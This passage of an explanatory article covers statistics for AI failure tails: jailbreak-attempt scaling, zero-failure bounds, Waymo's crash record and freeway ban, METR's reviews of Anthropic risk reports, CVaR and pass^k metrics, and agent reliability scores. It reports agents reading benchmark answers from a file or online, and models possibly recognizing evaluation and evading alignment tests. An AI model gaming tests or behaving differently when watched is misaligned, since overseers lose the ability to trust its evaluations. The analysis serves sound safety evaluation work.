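∫ e^(−kp) C p^(b−1) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The last integral, Γ(b), doesn't depend on k. The share of prompts without a success therefore falls as k^(−b), even though the chance of no success on any single prompt falls exponentially.

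If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, then b is 1 and the exact share is 1/(k + 1). After 9 attempts, 10% of prompts have had no success, and after 99 attempts, 1% still haven't. If every prompt had a p of one half, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts. A smaller b means more prompts with very low probabilities. When b is 0.5, cutting the remaining share by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many attempts.

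Schaeffer and colleagues also show the converse. If the share falls as k^(−b), the density near zero must have the form p^(b−1), provided the density is reasonably smooth and no prompt has a p of exactly zero. If some prompts can never succeed, the share levels off instead.

The quantity that is heavy-tailed in the strict sense is 1/p, the average number of attempts a prompt needs, which has no maximum. It exceeds t when p is below 1/t, which happens for a fraction of about (C/b)·t^(−b) of prompts, so 1/p has a power-law tail with ξ = 1/b.

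This tail consists of the prompts that fail least often. It matters to safety testers because many prompts that look safe after a hundred attempts may eventually fail. Consistent with this, Broadwater and Broadwater found that the number of prompts with an unsafe answer doubled when they collected more answers, though their two counts can't establish a power law. Concentration depends instead on the prompts that fail most often, as do methods that forecast rare failures from the highest failure probabilities in a sample.

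Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on data from the earlier studies, which covered the Pythia family of small models on 128 competition mathematics problems, and Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 harmful requests. On individual prompts, the chance of no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts in every case. The distributions of p had roughly the predicted shape near zero for every model except Llama 3 8B. Attackers had jailbroken that model on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

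With so few prompts, a power law can appear only over a limited range. Any finite set has a prompt with the lowest p, and after enough attempts the remaining share falls exponentially at that prompt's rate. Researchers also can't measure a p much smaller than one divided by the number of attempts they make. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern may appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems of varying difficulty, and partly because power laws attract more attention from researchers. Neither reason applies to requests in ordinary use, where the distribution of p near zero could be quite different.

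## How can an average mislead a decision to deploy?

Many decisions to deploy an AI system don't depend on the tail of its failure distribution. Suppose a company wants software to sort a million invoices a month, and each misfiled invoice costs $5 to correct. If the software misfiles 0.2% of them, its errors cost $10,000 a month. If clerks misfile 0.5%, their errors cost $25,000 a month. The software's errors cost less whether they are spread across every supplier or concentrated in a few.

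The average is the right number here because every error costs the same, the costs add up, and the invoices in the test are like the ones in daily use. Under those conditions,

expected cost = N × m × c,

where N is the number of requests, m is the average error rate and c is the cost of one failure. If any of the conditions fails, a system with a lower m can be the worse choice. Even if they all hold, the company has to estimate m from a test.

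### A test without failures

Suppose a model passes n independent tests. If its true failure rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 3,000 failures, so this result is weak evidence for deploying a product to millions of users. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million requests would take about three million tests without a failure.

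The tests also have to be independent. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail. A tester who tries 1,000 different prompts has a 0.004% chance of missing every failing prompt. A tester who tries 100 prompts ten times each also gets 1,000 answers, but has a 37% chance of missing every failing prompt.

The bound on the failure rate is much weaker for small groups. If a group sends 1% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 includes about ten from that group. Even if none of those ten fails, we can't rule out a failure rate of 25% for the group.

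### A change in who uses the product

The average error rate is a weighted sum,

m = Σ w_g r_g,

where w_g is the share of requests that come from group g and r_g is the failure rate for that group. A launch in a new country can change the weights. If the users for whom Model B fails grow from 1% to 20% of its traffic, its error rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, while Model A's stays at 0.1%.

A change in the mix of requests can also reverse which of two models has the lower average error rate. Suppose one model fails on 10% of requests in a particular language and 0.1% of all others, and a second model fails on 0.5% of requests in every language. When 1% of requests are in that language, the first model has an error rate of about 0.2% and looks much better. When more than about 4% are, the second model makes fewer errors.

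Anthropic's study of personal guidance found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the total, and in 9% of conversations overall. Those figures imply a rate of about 6.8% on other subjects. If relationships grew to 40% of conversations, the overall rate would rise to about 14%. The sycophancy could itself cause such a shift, if people who like being agreed with come back more often.

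### Fewer errors but more harm

The next comparison uses invented numbers for two models, C and D. A severe error costs $100,000 and a minor one costs $10.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a million requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Severe errors | 20 | 3 |
| Minor errors | 980 | 2,997 |
| Total cost | about $2.01 million | about $330,000 |
| Chance of seeing a severe error in 10,000 tests | 18% | 3% |

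Model C makes a third as many errors as Model D but does six times as much damage. A test of 10,000 prompts would probably show about 10 minor errors for C, about 30 for D and no severe errors for either, so a company that relied on this test would choose C. Grading the errors by severity wouldn't help unless the test was large enough to include some severe ones.

### Copies that fail together

Failures that happen together can also do more harm than the same number spread out over time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same model, each copy has a 0.1% chance of breaking down on any day, and a support team can handle ten breakdowns at once. If the copies fail independently, there is one breakdown a day on average, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in 100 million. But if the cause is something that every copy receives at once, such as a badly formatted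 update to a drug database, all 1,000 may fail together about once every three years. The average is still one breakdown a day, but the support team can't handle 1,000 at once.

A slight tendency to fail together can matter in a large fleet. If N copies each fail with probability m, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance in the number of failures is

N m(1 − m) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large.

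Shared failures also make a second copy less useful as a check on the first. If two copies answer the same random prompt independently, the chance that both fail is E[p(x)²]. That chance is one in a million for Model A but one in 10,000 for Model B.

Many driverless cars run the same system in the same places. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, 2026. One event isn't enough to measure how correlated the cars' failures are, and human drivers also follow each other into closed lanes. But cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, and a correction for one car can reach all of them.

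### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than estimated for human drivers. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
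|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The reduction is large everywhere, but its exact size depends on the mix of cities and the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

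Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so both results could be right.

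The 3/n bound helps interpret Waymo's record on the most serious crashes. In Atlanta, its cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. But they drove only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper bound is about 0.35 such crashes per million miles, above the city's human rate of 0.22. Drivers at the human rate would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash. Waymo's cars also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, so the bound there is about 0.045, well below that city's human rate of 0.15.

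Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Its injury rate counts a fatal crash and a sprained wrist equally, so the 82% reduction in that rate doesn't show whether deaths have fallen by the same proportion.

### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026. In a statement to KQED, quoted in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the department called these operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back traffic.

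The department had already imposed restrictions and required corrections after similar incidents on May 18. TechCrunch reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to stop them driving into highway construction zones. The November ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it doesn't contradict the DMV's finding. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Even a freeway crash rate might not have revealed the problem, because a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, no collisions or injuries resulted.

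A rate per mile can also make this kind of failure look rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets an active closure once every 100,000 freeway miles and drives into one in ten of the closures it meets. It then drives into a closure once per million freeway miles. But each time a car reaches a closure, the people working there face a 10% chance that it will drive in.

The city data still support keeping Waymo's cars on city streets. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 3.1 lower than the human average of 3.77, so replacing ten million miles of its city driving with average human driving would add about 31 injury crashes. A ban on all driving would have given up this benefit to fix a problem on freeways. The DMV's restriction applies to both the deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including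 LA* (2026), but still allows city driving.

The argument for the restriction is that the failures had a known location, recurred after an attempted fix and put workers at risk. Its main weakness is that nobody has published a good comparison of Waymo and human drivers on freeways. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways outside construction zones, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents by moving passengers to human-driven cars. A ban covering only construction zones would avoid this, but the cars would have to recognize those zones reliably, and they had failed to do so.

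Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A fault in shared software could affect cars in Phoenix or Miami as easily as those in California.

### Rare situations on the road

Construction zones are common enough for a regulator to notice a pattern. Philip Koopman, who researches driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was concerned about situations that are each too rare to reveal one. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he argued that developers can't make a car safe enough just by driving it and fixing surprises one at a time as they appear. If the surprises come from a very large number of rare situations, each fix barely reduces how often surprises happen.

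Suppose two cars each meet a situation they can't handle once per million miles on average. The first car has 100 such situations, each arising once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000, each arising once per 100 billion miles. Developers test each car for 200 million miles and correct how it handles each situation after the first occurrence.

Both cars had the same average rate of surprises before the test, but fixing the situations that appear during it improves the first car far more. Each of the first car's situations has a chance of e^(−2), or about 14%, of not appearing, so its rate of surprises falls more than sevenfold, to about one per 7.4 million miles. For each of the second car's situations, that chance is e^(−0.002), or 99.8%. Its developers fix about 200 situations, but its rate of surprises falls by only 0.2%.

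The heavy tail in this argument comes from how rare the situations are rather than how bad the crashes are. It resembles the tail of 1/p for prompts that almost never fail.

Waymo answers doubts about difficult situations by arguing that its crash rate would be higher if its cars couldn't handle them, since they drive millions of miles a week and regularly encounter things like a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. This is a good argument about total injuries on the streets where Waymo drives. Rare situations count toward a measured average in proportion to how often they occur, so a low injury rate over hundreds of millions of miles puts an upper limit on the combined harm from all of them.

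Koopman's argument is stronger when the average is not yet good enough and the developer hopes to improve it through more driving, or when a single rare event could be disastrous. It also matters when the cars move to new roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see it as a limitation that the data come only from pre-mapped urban roads. The freeway incursions don't show that Koopman was right, because they involved a familiar situation that an earlier fix had failed to resolve.

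### Why METR was not satisfied by low observed risk

Waymo can count injuries over hundreds of millions of miles of driving. An AI developer that wants to rule out a catastrophe has no such record, because even one catastrophe would be too many. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of whether its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, and concluded that the risk as of July was low.

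In October, METR published a review of this conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

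The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review.

The point about detection explains why seeing few failures was not enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it catches 30%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. Repeating an insensitive test doesn't help if every run misses the problem for the same reason, such as the model recognizing that it is being tested.

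In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results of the alignment tests, and it knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. Such a record is good evidence against common failures, but much weaker evidence against failures that happen only when an unusual opportunity arises.

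Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe context-dependent misalignment, it mainly claims that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. If a model misbehaved on one prompt in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random prompts would have a 90% chance of finding no misbehavior.

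### How developers state their thresholds

Expected harm is also an average, but one weighted by severity, and it is hard to estimate when the worst outcomes have never happened. Anthropic expresses its overall conclusions in words. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between Anthropic's first and second reports. Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much.

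The same commentary describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens requests or answers) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A failure rate measured with every safeguard working doesn't include the chance that one is missing, and a missing safeguard can affect many requests at once.

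Other thresholds depend on what a model can do rather than how often it fails. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a model in its "High" category for biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

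Using a capability threshold avoids the need to estimate a very small failure rate, but it can't show how likely a capable model is to cause harm once safeguards are in place. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

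A numerical limit would be easier to check in principle, but a very low one would take a lot of testing. By the 3/n bound, showing with 95% confidence that a model takes a catastrophic action in fewer than one in ten million sessions would require 30 million independent sessions without such an action. Those sessions would all have to resemble real use and be graded correctly.

Waymo says it uses a safety case, rather than its average crash rate, to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument that breaks down the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them before release. Waymo then uses crash rates to check that process after deployment. A safety case can set a separate requirement for construction zones, however few miles are driven in them, but it still depends on the developer identifying the hazard and testing the fix properly.

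## Which statistics describe the tail?

A developer who wants to report more than an average can choose from several statistics, and each measures something different. Suppose a shop tests a customer service chatbot on 1,000 prompts, all equally common in its traffic. The table uses invented figures.

| Request | Prompts | Failure probability of each prompt | Cost of a failure | Expected failures |
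|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store information | 700 | 1% | $1 | 7 |
| Order tracking | 200 | 2% | $10 | 4 |
| Refund in dollars | 80 | 10% | $50 | 8 |
| Refund in another currency | 10 | 50% | $50 | 5 |
| Account deletion | 10 | 10% | $1,000 | 1 |

If the chatbot answers each prompt once, it should fail about 25 times, so its average error rate is 2.5%. Failures cost the shop about $1.70 per request on average. Five other statistics give a fuller picture:

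| Statistic | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of cost | $50 | What is the most a request costs, leaving out the worst 1%? |
| CVaR of cost, worst 1% | $145 | What do the worst 1% of requests cost on average? |
| Worst stratum's rate | 14.4% | How often does the chatbot fail on the subject it handles worst? |
| Share of failures from the worst 1% of prompts | 20% | How many failures would fixing a few prompts prevent? |
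| pass^8 | 85.5% | How often would it get the same request right eight times in a row? |

### How to calculate them

A percentile, also called a quantile or value-at-risk, is a cutoff. The 99th percentile here would still be $50 if a failed account deletion cost a million dollars, because those failures make up only 0.1% of requests.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss across a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%, so it reflects how large the losses beyond the cutoff are. If the worst 1,000 of 100,000 requests were 100 failed account deletions at $1,000 each and 900 failed refunds at $50 each, they would cost $145,000 in total, for a CVaR of $145 per request. If each failed deletion cost $1 million instead, the CVaR would be about $100,000. CVaR measures the size of the tail without requiring an estimate of the tail index, which Zhou found to be fragile.

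The worst stratum's failure rate depends on how the tester divides the prompts. Refunds fail 13 times in 90, or 14.4%, but a tester who separates refunds by currency would report a worst rate of 50%. Finer divisions also make the worst rate more subject to chance. If 20 strata all have a true failure rate of 2.5% and the tester grades 50 answers in each, there is a 52% chance that at least one will have an observed failure rate of 8% or more.

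The worst 1% of prompts by failure rate are the ten refunds in another currency, which account for 5 of the 25 failures but only 15% of the cost. The ten account deletion prompts account for 59% of the cost, so a developer who wants to reduce harm should start with them, even though they produce the fewest failures.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, summarizes how concentrated failures are across all prompts. It is 0 when every prompt has the same failure probability and approaches 1 when a tiny share of prompts causes all the failures. For the shop's chatbot it is 0.53.

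### When CVaR adds nothing

CVaR gives no new information about a single pass-or-fail outcome. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0. If the error rate p is below the chosen fraction α, the worst fraction contains every failure and some successes, so its average is p/α. If p is above α, the worst fraction contains only failures. In both cases,

CVaR = min(1, p/α).

Model A's errors are spread evenly across users and Model B's fall on 1% of users, but both models have a CVaR of 10% over the worst 1% of answers.

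Severity scores make CVaR more useful only if the chosen fraction is small enough. The CVaR of cost over the worst 5% of the shop's requests is $34. That is just the average cost over all requests multiplied by 20, because the worst 5% includes every failure.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, because the tester can then estimate each prompt's failure probability p(x) and average it over the worst 1% of prompts. The true average is 0.1% for Model A and 10% for Model B, but estimates from too few answers can make Model A look like Model B. With ten answers per prompt, just under 1% of Model A's prompts fail at least once, nearly all of them exactly once, so its worst 1% of prompts seem to fail about 10% of the time.

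The solution is to pick the worst prompts using one set of answers and measure their failure rate using another. With ten answers for each step, Model A's worst prompts fail 0.1% of the time on the new answers, and Model B's fail about 6.5% of the time. Model B's rate is below 10% because the tester misses about a third of its bad prompts, which don't fail in any of the first ten answers.

The share of failures from the worst prompts has the same problem. If the shop collects one answer per prompt, about 25 prompts fail. Any ten of those count as the worst 1%, and they account for about 40% of the failures whatever each prompt's true probability of failure is.

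### Why pass^k rewards concentration

The chance that a system succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task is

pass^k = E[(1 − p(x))^k].

Two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) can have the same 90% average success rate but very different scores on pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

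The agent with concentrated failures gets the higher score, as it would on the strict version of Humanity's First Exam. A company may want this ranking if it can recognize the tasks the agent can't do and give them to its staff. Otherwise, customers with those tasks would never get help, however many times they tried.

A tester can tell the two agents apart by also reporting pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For k = 8, it is almost 100% for the agent that is equally likely to succeed on every task and 90% for the other.

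Raising an observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If a task succeeds in four of five runs, a better estimate of pass^2 is the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which is 6 of 10, or 60%. Squaring the success rate gives 64%.

### An early ranking by tail risk

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of statistic can change which model looks best. They compared 12 models, all now outdated, on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic quality measures into one score for each answer.

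Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others. Nitsure and colleagues then compared the models' average scores on their worst fraction of answers, for every possible size of that fraction, and Flan-T5 came close to last. This tail ranking also agreed better with a ranking based on ChatGPT's grades than the win-rate ranking did.

This is good evidence against win rates, which don't measure how badly a model loses, but weaker evidence that tail statistics improve on an average score. The comparison included tail averages for every fraction up to 100%, and at 100% the tail average is the ordinary average. Flan-T5 also came close to last when Nitsure and colleagues compared percentiles, and in their separate test of toxic language, the rankings by percentile and by tail average mostly agreed.

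### Guarantees from a finite sample

The shop's table gives the true probabilities, but a real tester has only a sample, which may not include the worst cases. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to calculate upper bounds on percentiles and CVaR that hold with a chosen level of confidence. The method works for any shape of loss distribution, but the losses in the sample must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in use. A useful bound on CVaR also requires a maximum possible loss.

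In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used these bounds to choose a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. In their example, a company with 3,500 graded answers wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simplest bound to work through uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of losses below any value differs between the sample and the full distribution by at most

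ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

1. With n = 3,500 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.
2. The true 92.5th percentile is therefore no higher than the sample's 94.8th percentile, which is the 3,318th lowest score.
3. The system prompt passes if that score is 0.05 or less, so no more than 182 of the 3,500 answers (5.2%) may exceed 0.05.
4. To bound the CVaR over the worst 7.5% of answers, the company replaces each percentile with the one 2.3 points higher and takes the average. The sample has nothing above its 100th percentile, so the company has to assume the maximum score of 1 for the last 2.3 points.

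Because of that last step, the bound on CVaR is at least 0.023/0.075, or about 0.31, even if every answer in the sample scores zero. A tester who saw no failures could get a much tighter bound from the 3/n rule, which puts the share of answers with any toxicity below about 0.09% and therefore the CVaR below about 0.011.

The DKW bound is loose because it uses the same margin for every percentile, even though a sample determines the extreme percentiles more precisely than the middle ones. Snell and colleagues therefore adapted the Berk–Jones statistic, which allows a narrower margin near the ends. On an image labeling task with a maximum loss of 1, the DKW upper bound on the CVaR was also 1. Their best method lowered the bound to 0.419, and the actual CVaR was 0.207.

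Zollo and colleagues used a Berk–Jones bound to compare 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL. The prompt with the most helpful answers on average exceeded the toxicity limit. With that prompt, the answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested using a bomb to sabotage a roller coaster. With the most helpful prompt that met the limit, the model refused to answer the same question. But the guarantee only covers toxicity at the 92.5th percentile, so up to 7.5% of answers could still be extremely toxic.

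### Tighter bounds

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep CVaR below a chosen limit without retraining the model. An automated scorer and people both rate several answers to each prompt. The method then finds the highest cutoff on the automated score that keeps the CVaR of human-rated harm within the limit. In use, the chatbot generates answers until one scores below the cutoff.

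At 95% confidence, their bound is roughly the estimated CVaR plus 1.645 standard errors. In their tests, it kept the CVaR of toxicity within the limit and required discarding fewer answers than the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds. However, the tests used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters, and a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the automated scorer.

The mathematical guarantee holds only as the sample becomes very large. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 200 calibration examples on three tasks involving images or text. It kept CVaR within the limit in only about 84% of runs, below the required confidence. Older methods kept it within the limit in every run but were much too cautious.

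Shi and colleagues developed an alternative that holds for small samples. Sorting n known losses divides the scale into n + 1 intervals. If future losses come from the same distribution, every way of distributing them among the intervals is equally likely. For example, with two known losses, one future loss has a one-third chance of falling in each of the three intervals. The method treats each future loss as if it were at the top of its interval, calculates the CVaR for each arrangement, and picks a bound that covers enough of the arrangements. It kept CVaR within the limit in 92.5% to 96% of runs. On the task of finding polyps in medical images, its actual CVaR differed from the limit by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for the older methods.

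### What breaks a guarantee

A change in the prompts can invalidate any of these bounds. Zollo and colleagues used ordinary chatbot requests to calculate an upper bound of 0.00078 on median toxicity. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the actual median was 0.00083, which exceeded the bound. Correcting for the different mix of prompts gave a valid bound of 0.01541, almost 19 times the actual median. The correction also assumes that the same prompt leads to the same distribution of losses in both settings.

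Testing many options also makes the stated confidence too high. If a company tests 20 system prompts and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly approving each one, it could easily approve one that breaks the limit. Snell and colleagues divide the allowed risk by the number of options, so each of the 20 prompts would have to pass at 99.75% confidence.

Bounding losses that have no maximum requires further assumptions. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018) derived a bound for such losses in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, but only for light-tailed distributions. That bound won't apply if financial losses from AI failures turn out to be heavy-tailed. A bound also covers only what the scores measure, so a bound on Detoxify's scores doesn't limit harm that Detoxify fails to detect.

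### Princeton's reliability metrics

An agent can fail in ways that a single loss score doesn't capture, such as working only when the user phrases a request in a certain way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The table shows how the group scores vary across the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

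| Group | What the metrics cover | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, and use of time and money on repeated runs | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changes in data format, and rewording | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both | 0.43 to 0.84 |
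| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how mild its violations are | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 τ-bench tasks, in which the agent handles airline customers' requests. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because those had errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

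Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

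Part of this gap comes from how the metrics are defined. Outcome consistency for a task is (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed. A task the agent always fails scores 1, and one it completes 90% of the time scores 0.64. The agent with 16.7% accuracy therefore has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. When an agent goes from always failing a task to sometimes succeeding, its accuracy rises and its consistency falls. Most agents' robustness scores had little room to improve because they were already close to 1.

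The individual metric scores are more useful than the overall score. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, while most handled tool failures well.

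Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. But their safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score 0.99. A count of severe violations would show the problem more clearly. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and a language model judged how severe they were.

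The tracker also describes two corrections. The original formula for outcome consistency gave any task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes in five runs scored the same as two. The corrected score for four successes is 0.36. The researchers found that agents could read some GAIA answers in a file or look them up online, and blocked both routes.

### Clustered standard errors

Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results, but these aren't independent, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. The usual standard error, which assumes independence, would therefore be too small. The same problem arises when several questions refer to one passage of text or one user sends many requests.

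Miller recommends clustered standard errors in such cases. If s_i is the score on question i, m the average and n the number of questions,

SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − m)(s_j − m),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If related questions tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

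With Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was 1.88 times the usual one on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, so the 2,500 MGSM questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

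Comparing the usual standard error with one clustered by user can also reveal concentration. Suppose a tester picks 10,000 users at random and grades 100 requests from each. For Model A, the two standard errors are about the same. For Model B, the clustered one is about 3.3 times as large, which shows that failures cluster by user. Using it widens the 95% interval for Model B's failure rate from 0.094%–0.106% to about 0.08%–0.12%.

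*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors, including for repeated answers to the same question. These formulas still need a reasonably large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model passes all 20 questions in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

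### What to print beside the average

Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and clusters, with the standard error in parentheses below each score. A model report could add a few lines about the tail. If the shop collected ten answers to each of its 1,000 prompts, a typical report might contain:

| Line in the report | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error rate, with clustered standard error | 2.5% (0.23%) |
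| Worst stratum, with 95% interval | Refunds: 14.4% (11% to 18%), 90 prompts |
| Failures costing $1,000 or more | 10 in 10,000 answers, all on account deletion |
| CVaR of cost, worst 1% of answers | $145 |
| Share of failures from the worst 1% of prompts | About 14% |
| pass^8 and pass@8 | 85.5% and over 99.9% |

The shop estimates that the worst prompts account for 14% of failures, but the true share is 20%. It uses five answers per prompt to pick the worst prompts and the other five to measure their share of failures, and five answers aren't enough to identify all ten of the worst prompts. More answers per prompt would bring the estimate closer to 20%.

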